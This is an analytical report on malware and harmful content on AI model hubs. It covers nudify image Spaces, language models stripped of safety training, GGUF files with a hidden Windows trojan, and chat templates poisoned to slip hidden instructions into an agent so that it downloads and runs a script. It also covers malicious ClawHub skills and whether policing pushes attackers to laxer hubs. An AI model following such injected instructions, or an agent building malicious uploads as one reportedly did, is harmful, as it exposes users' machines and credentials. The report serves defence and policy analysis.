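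On 25 June, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories. They had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these checked what they produced, and none checked what users submitted. The test covered only the Spaces' own code, so it would not detect safeguards built into the models or elsewhere on Hugging Face's systems.

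The researchers therefore also tested nine models that powered leading image-editing Spaces, prompting each to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so on the first attempt, without any trick to get around safeguards. Nine models are too few for a reliable percentage, but they were among the easiest for visitors to find.

For the last test, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces and recorded a week of requests. The Spaces produced no images and returned an error message to every user. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. An AI model sorted these by content, and the researchers checked a subset of its decisions by hand.

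The model classed 73% of the requests as sexual. Of these, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable individuals. This is very different from Civitai's tagged models and suggests that celebrities are a small part of the problem on Spaces. But the researchers could not tell how many of the other people were real rather than AI-generated.

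Bouchaud and Semenzin report that 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 4.9% of all requests, targeted a minor. In a technical note the following month, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) put the share at up to 4.5%. They don't explain the difference, but even the lower figure would mean dozens of requests in a single week.

AI Forensics considers 73% a low estimate for image-editing Spaces in general, because it did not advertise its own Space as a way to make sexual images. But the error message could have inflated the figure, since someone whose request failed may have reworded it several times, and each version would count separately. The researchers deliberately recorded nothing that could identify users, so they don't know how many people made the requests. The test shows that people try to make sexual images in ordinary-looking Spaces, but the 73%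 may not apply to other Spaces and certainly doesn't apply to Hugging Face as a whole.

AI Forensics shared its findings with Hugging Face before publication and planned to include some of the company's feedback, but the published report does not quote a response. Some people later objected that Hugging Face can't moderate Spaces because they run whatever code users write. Bouchaud and Faddoul responded by building a prototype that sends an image to a Space and checks whether the result is sexual and still has the same face. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% used a common framework that usually allows this kind of automatic testing. The prototype found several that could undress people in images.

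The prototype can misjudge faces and miss degrading images that contain no nudity. It also needs a picture to start from, so it would not detect the celebrity LoRAs from Civitai, which can produce a likeness from a written description.

The law may give the company a stronger reason to act. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make sexual images of people without their consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against this use. The ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026, subject to formal adoption by the Council of the EU. It is less clear what the ban requires of a hub that hosts other people's apps. Britain has also passed a law against distributing such tools, but it was not yet in force when Transformer published its second investigation.

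### Language models without safety training

Hugging Face faces a similar dispute over the thousands of language models it hosts that no longer refuse harmful requests. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker questioned whether the site was following its own policy on these models.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an unrestricted AI model that its developer had marketed for cyberattacks, but the developer still had other unrestricted models on the site, according to 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Chinese-language article that draws on Stokel-Walker's report. One of these had a claimed refusal rate of only 7.5% for harmful requests. Other users were openly offering models for cyberattacks.

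As of May 2026, Hugging Face banned content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. A model marketed for cyberattacks fits this description, but an uncensored model made for writing fiction doesn't clearly fit it. Hugging Face could therefore defend removing the first and keeping the second. Leaving up other models marketed for cyberattacks is harder to defend.

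A rule that depends on how a model is marketed is also easy to get around, because uploaders can rewrite the model card to mention "research" and publish the same weights. Testing what the model can do would be more reliable, but many general-purpose models would fail too, since the knowledge needed to find a security flaw is useful for both attack and defence.

The developer of one tool for removing safety training reportedly believes most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, agrees that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but he sees an obvious risk in giving them away and thinks Hugging Face should discuss its hosting policy. Supporters of open models add that outsiders can examine them more easily and hold their makers to account.

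Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. The risks also grow as the underlying models improve. According to 何, Anthropic tested the model that the removed version was based on and found that it produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request in the test. The AI researcher Andrew Arditi suggests looking for ways to customise models without removing almost all of their safeguards.

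The argument for removal is stronger for sexual models of real people. Each one has an identifiable victim, and it is hard to think of a profession that needs them, whereas security researchers have a plausible use for a model that will discuss attacks. Depicting real people can still be legitimate. 404 Media notes that two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might use those for satire. Some people may also want a model of themselves.

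Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* favours weighing such tensions in each context. That is a reasonable approach to satire, but it requires someone to look at the models, and they could easily miss thousands of files with generic names. Hawkins and colleagues propose that hubs ask for evidence of consent before they host a model of a real person. Uploaders would have to supply the evidence, but the hub would have to verify it. Ghosh and colleagues found four bounties on Civitai whose requesters claimed to be the person depicted or that person's spouse, and other users had no way to check these claims.

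## A malicious file removed from Hugging Face and still served by Ollama

By 28 November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled five repositories that contained malicious language models. On 29 November, Ollama still served an exact copy of one of the files. Copies of Civitai's models of real people also remained elsewhere after their removal, but the malicious files could harm whoever downloaded them.

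### The scan of 26 November

Düzgün found the five repositories while working on Malspark, a security research project, by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), an article on a Japanese site about running models at home, explains the method. The 226,310 GGUF repositories held 2.56 petabytes of weights, far too much to download, so the scanner fetched only the beginning and end of each file. It read 572,184 chat templates without running them. A manual check then excluded security tests and research samples, which left five repositories from two accounts.

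That is about one malicious repository in every 45,000 with GGUF files. The figure is a minimum because the scanner didn't fetch the middle of each file, where malicious data could be hidden. In the laboratory, Düzgün also hid data in blocks of weights that don't affect a model's answers, and such blocks can be in the middle of a file. The scan also couldn't count malicious models that Hugging Face had already removed.

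The rate also depends on what counts as malicious. *Canary*, an undated audit of 185,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face, found 24 malicious templates, or about 13 per 100,000, which is six times Düzgün's rate. *Canary* looks for templates that secretly change what a model tells the user. If the 24 include researchers' demonstrations, which Düzgün left out, the two results may not conflict.

### Mir2k: a program in the unused end of the file

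A new account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models on 22 and 24 November. It had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B. These could have given the attacker a head start when the real models came out.

Each of Mir2k's two models had a Windows program called ollie after its weights. Programs that run GGUF files ignore anything after the weights, so the models answered normally and ollie would run only if a person started it. The attacker used the chat template to get someone to start it.

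Both templates were clean at upload, so anyone who inspected them that day would have found nothing wrong. On 26 November Mir2k replaced them with versions containing an instruction to begin every answer with a particular Windows command. Anyone who copied and ran the command would extract ollie from the model file and start it. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that Mir2k rewrote the templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart.

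Once running, ollie gives the attacker remote control of the computer. It can record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, and it mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. It also steals passwords saved in three browsers and targets two cryptocurrency wallets. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI site, ollie can't read passwords protected by Chrome's newer encryption. Ending its process crashes Windows, so KIberblick advises people who suspect an infection to disconnect the computer first.

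### timdedid: instructions the user does not see

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and aimed them at people who work in security. When a user's message contained a common English phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to the model's input. The instruction did not appear in the chat window, and the files contained no hidden program.

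It instructed the model to download and run a script. This only works if the model is part of an agent, a program that lets a model use tools such as a command line. The model would also have to follow the instruction, and the agent would need permission to run the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so it is unclear what the script would have done.

Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* had described this method more than a year earlier, in July 2025. It warned that an attacker can put lasting instructions in a GGUF template, and that a repository can display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a poisoned one, so reading the web page is not a reliable check. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) extended the tests to 18 models and four of the programs that run them. The attacker needs only an altered template and somewhere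 to share the file, not access to the model's training or a flaw in the user's software.

An older template attack depended on a flaw in a Python library for GGUF models. The library processed templates without restrictions, so a malicious template could run code on the computer. According to JFrog, this attack does not work in version 0.2.72 or later of the library, or in Ollama. Those protections don't help against timdedid's template, which uses the template language as intended and leaves the harmful action to the agent.

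### How many people the files reached

Hugging Face counted 1,502 downloads of the five models at the time of the scan and 2,428 a day later. Most of the increase came from Mir2k's two models. There may be fewer victims than the more than 2,400 in the title of Düzgün's report, because one person may have downloaded several versions of a model and others may never have opened the files.

Most people who did open a file were probably unharmed. Mir2k's models were dangerous only to Windows users who ran the command. The models had been downloaded 1,946 times by 27 November. At least 1,020 of those downloads happened by the time of the scan, and many were probably copies from before the template change, which contain ollie but don't produce the command. The timdedid models, with 482 downloads, could do harm only through an agent with command-line access.

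More than 2,428 people may have received the files, although Faisal describes that number as an upper limit. The count had reached 2,807 by 28 November, and it leaves out downloads from Ollama. Nobody has published a figure for infected computers.

### Why the scanners missed them

PickleScan could work correctly and still find nothing in these files, because GGUF files contain none of the Python instructions that a pickle scanner looks for. Mir2k's hidden program was Windows software that no Python loader would open, and the poisoned templates were ordinary template logic and English or French sentences.

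A general antivirus program is more likely to recognise ollie, but the attacker had prepared for that. One model file had filler after the program, so a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other file, compression removed the patterns that identify a Windows program. According to Faisal, neither antivirus engines nor pickle scanners flagged the live files in Düzgün's tests.

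Hugging Face's virus scan also covers only files smaller than 2 gigabytes, according to company documentation cited by KIberblick. This is a large exception to the company's practice of scanning every upload, because many language models exceed that size even after compression. Mir2k's more popular model has nine billion parameters, so the virus scanner may never have checked it.

The safetensors loader rejects files with extra data, so using that format would have prevented Mir2k from adding a program to the end of a weights file. The poisoned templates would still have been possible, because safetensors models have chat templates too. Hodgkinson makes the general point in *Trust at Inference Time* that a model with clean weights can still behave unexpectedly if someone has tampered with the templates and instructions around it.

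### The copy on Ollama

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | Ollama |
|---|---|---|
| 21–24 November | timdedid and Mir2k upload the five models | Upload date unknown |
| 26 November | Mir2k rewrites its templates; 1,502 downloads | Unknown |
| 27 November | Düzgün publishes the findings; all five models still online, with 2,428 downloads | Unknown |
| 28 November | All five disabled; 2,807 downloads | Copy of a timdedid model available |
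| 29 November | All five still disabled | Copy still available; 173 downloads |

Hugging Face removed the file within about a day of Düzgün's report. Faisal says the company cited a breach of its content policy. The copy on Ollama was under the same account name, timdedid, so the attacker probably uploaded the model to both hubs.

KIberblick confirmed the match without downloading the model. It requested the manifest, a short list of the model's parts and their hashes, and compared the model file's hash with the SHA-256 hash that Düzgün had published. SHA-256 is a standard way to calculate a file's fingerprint, and two different files are so unlikely to have the same fingerprint that a match shows they are identical.

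The Ollama file therefore contained the poisoned template. The template may not have taken effect there, because someone who packages a model for Ollama can supply a separate template that replaces the one in the file. Faisal writes that the trap was intact but does not describe a test.

It is unclear whether Ollama has since removed the copy. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), published on 2 December, lists it among the affected models but does not report whether it was still available. KIberblick's check on 29 November is the latest dated evidence. That was the Sunday of the US Thanksgiving weekend, so a delay until then is weak evidence of Ollama's normal response time.

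### Ollama's rules for publishing and reporting

Anyone with an Ollama account can publish a model. According to a May 2026 copy of Ollama's *Importing a Model*, the publisher adds a cryptographic key to the account, puts their username in the model's name and uploads the model with one command. Other people can then download and run it with a single command.

The guide suggests Hugging Face as a source of GGUF files to import. A well-meaning user could therefore copy a malicious model to Ollama before anyone discovered the problem. After a removal, Ollama would have to find copies under other people's accounts as well as the attacker's.

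Neither the guide nor Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated in March, mentions a review or malware scan before a model becomes available. Ollama may still run checks that it doesn't document.

Ollama's terms forbid illegal activity and the transmission of "harmful, offensive, or illegal content", which would cover a trojan. Ollama can suspend or end a user's access for breaking these terms, so it has clear grounds to remove timdedid's model.

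Ollama gives copyright owners a named agent to write to, and its terms provide for removing the material and closing the accounts of repeat offenders. The terms describe no equivalent procedure for malicious models and list only a general contact address.

Ollama's *Security*, from version 0.9.0 of its software, gives an email address for reporting vulnerabilities. Ollama asks for steps to reproduce the problem and any possible mitigations, which suits a flaw in its program better than a dangerous upload. Someone who finds a malicious model could reasonably use that address, but it is unclear whether the maintainers handle such reports or how quickly.

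The terms and the publishing guide also don't describe any way to learn about removals on other hubs. The hubs may share this information privately, but if they do, it did not lead to prompt removal in this case. An identical file stayed on Ollama for at least a day after Hugging Face had disabled the original.

### How hubs could share hashes

Hubs could automate KIberblick's comparison. When Hugging Face disabled a model for containing malware, it would add the SHA-256 hash of each malicious file to a shared list, with the date and the reason. Ollama would compare the list with the files it held, block any that matched, and check new uploads against it. Ollama already identifies the parts of a model by their SHA-256 hashes, so it would not need to open the files again.

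One entry could have covered all three timdedid repositories and the copy on Ollama, because the model files were identical. A hub that kept records of who downloaded each file could also warn people who had downloaded a listed one. Hugging Face's link to VirusTotal already compares file fingerprints in a similar way.

Conventional scanners often flag harmless models, and a mistaken entry in the shared list could remove a legitimate model from every participating hub. The list should therefore contain only files that a person has confirmed as malicious, with enough evidence for another hub to check the decision. Uploaders would also need a way to appeal.

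The greater weakness is that a SHA-256 hash identifies only an exact copy. If an attacker changes one character in a model's description, the file gets a different hash, even though the model and the malware still work. Converting the weights to another level of compression has the same effect.

Mir2k showed how easily this can happen without anyone trying to avoid a list. A GGUF file contains its own template, so both rewrites on 26 November changed the hash of the whole file. Counting the original uploads, the two models had at least six hashes between them, although ollie and the weights stayed the same. A list with only the hashes from the first rewrite would have been out of date nine hours later.

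Hubs could make the list harder to evade by hashing the parts of a file separately. A known malicious template would then match even inside a different model. Hidden programs would take more work, because the hub would have to find each one, and sometimes decompress it, before hashing it. An attacker could still evade the list by adding a space to the template or slightly changing the program.

A rule about file structure would be more robust because it doesn't depend on recognising known malware. Local Model Watch reports a call for hubs and the programs that run models to reject GGUF files with unnecessary data after the last tensor. Such a rule would have stopped both of Mir2k's models at upload, before anyone knew about ollie. Attackers could move the program elsewhere in the file, so hubs would also need to check the padding between sections.

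Templates are harder to police because harmless ones also add text to a conversation. A hub could compare each template with the one from the model's original developer and have someone review any differences. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, looks for suspicious templates and hidden data and can rebuild a file without changing the weights. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advised people to read its code and run it in isolation, since it was only two days old.

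Users can also run a model with a template they have checked instead of the one in the file. This would disable timdedid's hidden instructions even in a copy that no hub had identified.

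## Whether stricter hubs push risk onto laxer ones

The malicious model that stayed on Ollama after Hugging Face disabled the original may not be a case of risk moving to a laxer hub, because nobody has published when the attacker uploaded it to Ollama. If the file was on both hubs from the start, Hugging Face's removal did not push it to Ollama, and Ollama's users would have faced the same danger if Hugging Face had done nothing.

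The displacement claim is that tightening one hub's rules or checks causes more harm on other hubs than there would otherwise have been. Displacement is complete if harm elsewhere rises by as much as it falls on the stricter hub, and partial if it rises by less. Showing displacement therefore requires evidence that one hub's strictness caused malware to appear on a laxer hub, not just that malware is there.

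Harmful material can end up on a laxer hub through three processes, which need different evidence.

| Process | Example among model hubs | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers choose a different hub for new uploads | No clear case | New attacks rise elsewhere soon after one hub tightens its checks |
| People re-upload banned material | Civitai's deleted models of real people, re-uploaded to Hugging Face | The same files appear elsewhere after the ban |
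| Copies survive because removals do not spread | The Ollama copy, and possibly models that OpenCSG has mirrored | Copies made before a removal remain available long after it |

Only the first two cases are displacement, because in the other the surviving copy was there before the removal. Civitai's ban clearly caused the re-uploads, but the models went to Hugging Face, which scans for malware more thoroughly than any other hub with documented practices. Hugging Face was laxer only about depictions of real people.

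### A model of the attacker's choice

An attacker who has time for only one upload would want the hub with the most expected victims. A rough formula is:

expected victims = downloads per day × days before removal × share of downloaders who run the file

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious model gets 500 downloads a day on a large hub, which removes it after 2 days, and 10 a day on a small hub, which removes it after 60 days. That makes 1,000 downloads on the large hub and 600 on the small one. If a tenth of downloaders on each hub run the file, the attacker gets 100 victims from the large hub and 60 from the small one. The attacker would do better on the large hub, even though the small one takes thirty times as long to remove the file. The small hub becomes the better target only if the large one removes the file in less than 1.2 days, before it reaches 600 downloads.

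Hugging Face has sometimes been slower than that. It disabled the five GGUF models of November 2026 four to seven days after upload. Warnings can also change which hub an attacker chooses. If a warning on the large hub halved the share of people who ran the file, that hub would yield only 50 victims and the small one would be the better target.

Total harm can fall even when the attacker moves. If the large hub cut its removal time to one day, the attacker would get only 500 downloads there and would switch to the small hub for 600. The small hub's users would be worse off, but total downloads would fall from 1,000 to 600. The attacker could have used the small hub from the start but chose the large one because it reached more people. Total harm could still rise if each victim on the small hub lost much more than each victim on the large one.

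The weakest assumption is that the attacker must choose one hub. Uploading takes almost no effort, and the attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models used both Hugging Face and ModelScope. In the example, an attacker who uploads to both hubs gets 1,600 downloads at first and 1,100 after the large hub speeds up. In that case, stricter policing reduces harm without shifting any of it to the other hub.

Attackers will move from stricter hubs to laxer ones only if something they need is scarce, such as established accounts or the time to write a convincing model card. Time may be getting less scarce, since an AI agent built and published the credential-stealing models that JFrog found in November 2026.

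### Why most reported malware comes from Hugging Face

Most reported malware on model hubs comes from Hugging Face, the most heavily scanned of them. Attackers may still be moving to laxer hubs, because report counts depend on how many attacks are found as well as how many occur. Heavier scanning could inflate Hugging Face's share of reports, an error known as detection bias.

Suppose a large hub has 100 malicious models and researchers find half of them, while a small hub has five reported cases. The published reports would be the same whether the small hub had ten malicious models and researchers found half, or had 100 and they found one in twenty. The first case would mean that attackers strongly prefer the large hub, and the second that they use both equally.

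There is evidence for both explanations. Some attackers have built campaigns around Hugging Face's large audience, as when someone pushed the fake Privacy Filter up the trending list, which would make little sense on a hub with few visitors. But researchers have also searched Hugging Face far more thoroughly, and nothing comparable to MalHug or Düzgün's scan has appeared for OpenCSG or Civitai.

The two explanations are hard to separate because researchers probably study Hugging Face partly for its large audience. Applying the same test to several hubs would help, but Ali and Case did this and found too few real attacks to settle the question.

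Ordinary software has the same problem. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) gathered 23,730 malicious packages from ten software ecosystems. Most came from PyPI and npm, the main public collections for Python and JavaScript, which the study attributes to attackers' preference for popular targets. That is plausible, but the counts may also be higher there because security companies watch popular collections most closely.

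### ClawHub, a new registry with few checks

ClawHub shows what can happen on a new site before it has many checks. It is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. A skill gives the agent written instructions for a task, usually in a file named SKILL.md. The agent may have access to the user's files, passwords and command line. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill required only this file and an account more than a week old.

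*ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov, working with an OpenClaw agent, found 341 malicious skills, or about 12%. Of these, 335 seemed to come from one campaign. Their pages looked professional but told users to install a "prerequisite" first. On Windows this was a trojan in a password-protected archive, which antivirus programs cannot open. On a Mac it was a script that fetched Atomic Stealer, which steals saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

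Other counts from the same weeks vary widely:

- Snyk's *ToxicSkills* reports 76 confirmed malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%. The security company's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), explains that its staff did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged.
- The security company Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks.
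- Antiy, a Chinese security company, had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. One account had published 677 of them.

The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) credits Snyk with finding about 900 malicious skills, roughly twelve times the number Snyk confirmed.

None of these figures measures the number of attackers. The twelve accounts Antiy identified published almost 100 malicious skills each on average, and one person could have controlled several accounts. *MalSkillBench* (2026) also concluded that the 703 malicious skills it examined from ClawHub came from a few large campaigns. A high percentage of malicious skills can therefore mean that a few people found a hub where they could upload repeatedly for free.

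ClawHub is good evidence that attackers will quickly exploit a popular registry with weak checks, but nobody has shown that these attackers came from a stricter site or would otherwise have attacked one, so it is poor evidence of displacement. ClawHub was also the large hub for OpenClaw users, a fast-growing audience with valuable things to steal, and 111 of the malicious skills in Koi's audit posed as cryptocurrency tools. The size and value of that audience explain the attacks at least as well as the weak checks do.

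Like the Mac version of the ClawHub attack, the fake Privacy Filter that appeared on Hugging Face three months later fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site. The shared technique doesn't show that the same people carried out both attacks, but if they did, they moved from a laxer site to a stricter one.

### What happened after ClawHub added scanning

ClawHub tightened its checks in February 2026, which made a before-and-after test possible. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub began checking each skill's fingerprint against VirusTotal's records and sending unknown skills for analysis. It approves skills that VirusTotal rates harmless, adds warnings to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills daily.

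Some attackers stayed on ClawHub and adapted. Unit 42 studied the hub from February to May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two, published on 17 May, used the same fake-prerequisite method as the original campaign but with new servers. Another contained 22 megabytes of filler, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. These five cases don't show how many attackers gave up or went elsewhere.

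The best available comparison comes from *MalSkills* (2026), which describes a detector of the same name. Its developers ran it on seven skill registries in early 2026 and reviewed all 620 skills it flagged, confirming 400 as malicious. Dividing each registry's confirmed cases by its number of entries gives an approximate rate.

| Registry | Entries | Confirmed malicious | Per 10,000 entries | Security checks mentioned in *MalSkills* |
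|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 37,858 | 230 | 61 | Yes |
| Skills.rest | 9,643 | 58 | 60 | No |
| SkillsMP | 11,064 | 35 | 32 | No |
| Smithery | 10,598 | 20 | 19 | No |
| SkillsLLM | 30,734 | 25 | 8 | No |
| Skills Directory | 34,092 | 25 | 7 | Yes |
| Skills.sh | 30,789 | 7 | 2 | Yes |

If strict registries pushed attackers onto lax ones, the registries without checks should have higher rates of malicious skills. Those registries together have about 22 malicious skills per 10,000 entries, while the three with checks have about 26. But this result depends entirely on ClawHub, without which the rate for registries with checks is only 5 per 10,000. That lower rate would fit displacement well, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that scanning removes malware and attackers do not move.

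Using one detector for all seven registries removes much, but not all, of the detection bias. The developers tested MalSkills on attacks that others had already discovered, so it may be better at recognising the kinds of attack common on ClawHub. The rates cover only skills still available when the researchers collected them, so they don't show how many each registry had already removed. About 9% of the entries were duplicates. A second scan with the same detector some months later could show whether malware rose on the other registries as ClawHub's checks improved.

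ClawHub's own scan results would be a poor substitute. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub's three scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked, or 38%. Two reviewers judged a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. After weighting the sample, the paper estimated that each scanner caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that needed attention. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills, and "needed attention" is broader than "malicious". Still, with scanners this inconsistent, a fall in warnings could result from a change in the scanners as easily as from a drop in attacks.

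### Crime, takedowns and planned attacks

Criminologists have studied displacement for much longer, mostly by testing whether extra police on one street push crime onto the next. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of policing focused on small, high-crime areas. Of the 40 tests for which it could calculate effects on the surrounding streets, 29 leaned towards less crime nearby and 11 towards displacement. Only one test found statistically significant displacement. The average effect was a small reduction in crime nearby (0.086 standard deviations).

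This is good evidence that displacement isn't inevitable, but it applies only loosely to model hubs. Most of the tests covered only the immediately surrounding area, and Braga and colleagues warn that crime can also move further away or change type, where researchers would miss it. An uploader can reach any hub in minutes, so hubs have no equivalent of a surrounding area. Police patrols also carry a risk of arrest, whereas an attacker caught by a scanner usually loses only a free account.

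A large experiment in Bogotá, which the review includes, was less encouraging. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* describes how the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Crime, especially property crime, moved to nearby streets, and the researchers could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3%. Homicides and rapes appeared to fall by about 5% citywide. One interpretation is that a stronger state presence deters crimes of passion more easily than crimes of calculation. Uploading malware for profit is a crime of calculation, so Bogotá's property crime is probably a better guide to it than the average of the 40 tests.

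Research on cybercrime suggests the same. Over a year, *Marked for Disruption* (2021) followed three operations that delivered malware to victims' computers. Their operators tended to move elsewhere after a takedown, and in one case they openly defied it. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) covers booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee. Earlier action against them caused considerable declines, but these were often short-lived, and some activity moved to other booters.

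Like most attackers on model hubs, the people in these cases attack others online for profit. But a booter has paying customers and a business worth rebuilding. Someone whose fake model disappears from Hugging Face can start again there under a new name, as the Qwen2 attacker apparently did. If returning is that easy, attackers have little reason to move to a laxer hub.

*Assessing the Aftermath* also describes how the UK's National Crime Agency curbed such attacks without shutting anything down. The agency spent a few thousand pounds on advertisements warning people who searched for them that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months, while those on other countries continued to rise. This probably worked because many customers were not committed criminals. Warnings seem less likely to deter someone who has already built a trojan, but they might deter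 some people from casually re-uploading a banned model.

### Banned communities that moved to their own sites

Studies of banned online communities are closer to the re-uploading of Civitai's models, since in both cases a group organised to save something that a site no longer allowed. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examined two Reddit communities, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Reddit stopped most members of the first from posting and banned the second, and each moved to its own website. The study used more than six million posts to compare activity in the 120 days before and after each move.

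Daily posts fell suddenly, by 55% of the earlier average in the Trump community and 73% in the incel community. The number of active users and newcomers also fell. Those who remained posted more per person, but this was because the most active members were more likely to move. Matching usernames across the old and new sites showed that these members had generally become less active too.

But the Trump community became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 42%, then began to decline slowly. The incel community showed no significant change in toxicity. Counting posts could understate the harm from a smaller, angrier community.

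The loss of activity probably applies partly to image models too. A banned model that reappears under a generic name is harder to find, much as a forum on an unfamiliar website attracts fewer newcomers. But a forum needs many people to keep posting, while one person can re-upload a thousand models that work as well as before. A fall in the number of uploaders would therefore be less reassuring than a fall in the number of people posting on a forum.

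Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also chose communities that had moved openly to public websites, where members were easier to follow than in private chat groups. Someone counting re-uploaded models on public hubs would likewise miss those that people exchange privately.

### Removed software that stays on other sites

The evidence is strongest for copies that remain available after the original is removed. Many mirrors automatically copy PyPI's packages. *IntelliRadar* (2024) reports that these mirrors receive no formal notice when PyPI removes a malicious package. It found more than 1,000 such packages on mirrors run by Chinese companies and universities. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found that 72% of malicious packages persisted for a long time after discovery.

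*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) still found more than 4,500 malicious packages on major PyPI mirrors. But the mirrors run by Alibaba Cloud and Huawei had only a few, so operators can evidently keep their mirrors fairly clean.

Individual users, or administrators who choose particular models, make many of the copies on model hubs, so a malicious model probably has fewer copies than a malicious Python package. But the copies are also harder to remove because no single automatic process could pass on deletions.

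App stores are a closer match in this respect, because developers upload the same app to several stores. *Beyond Google Play* (2018) compared Google Play with Chinese Android app stores. About eight months after a first check, Google had removed 84% of the apps flagged as potentially malicious, while the Chinese stores had each removed between 0.01% and 34.51%. Of the 11,623 suspicious apps that Google had removed and that had also appeared in at least one Chinese store, more than 70% were still available in at least one Chinese store.

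These figures show a large difference in enforcement, but they don't establish that Google's removals drove the apps to China, since many developers may have published in both places from the start. Either way, the Chinese stores could have protected their users by removing the apps once Google had.

The same thing has happened with code editor extensions. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious VS Code Extensions Steal Code From 17K Developers* reports that two malicious extensions disappeared from Microsoft's VS Code marketplace but stayed on Open VSX, a smaller marketplace for similar editors. In October 2025 the Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, announced that it would scan extensions at publication and was working with other marketplaces to share threat information. Scanning at publication makes new attacks harder, but removing a malicious extension already in the catalogue requires a later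 scan or a warning from another marketplace.
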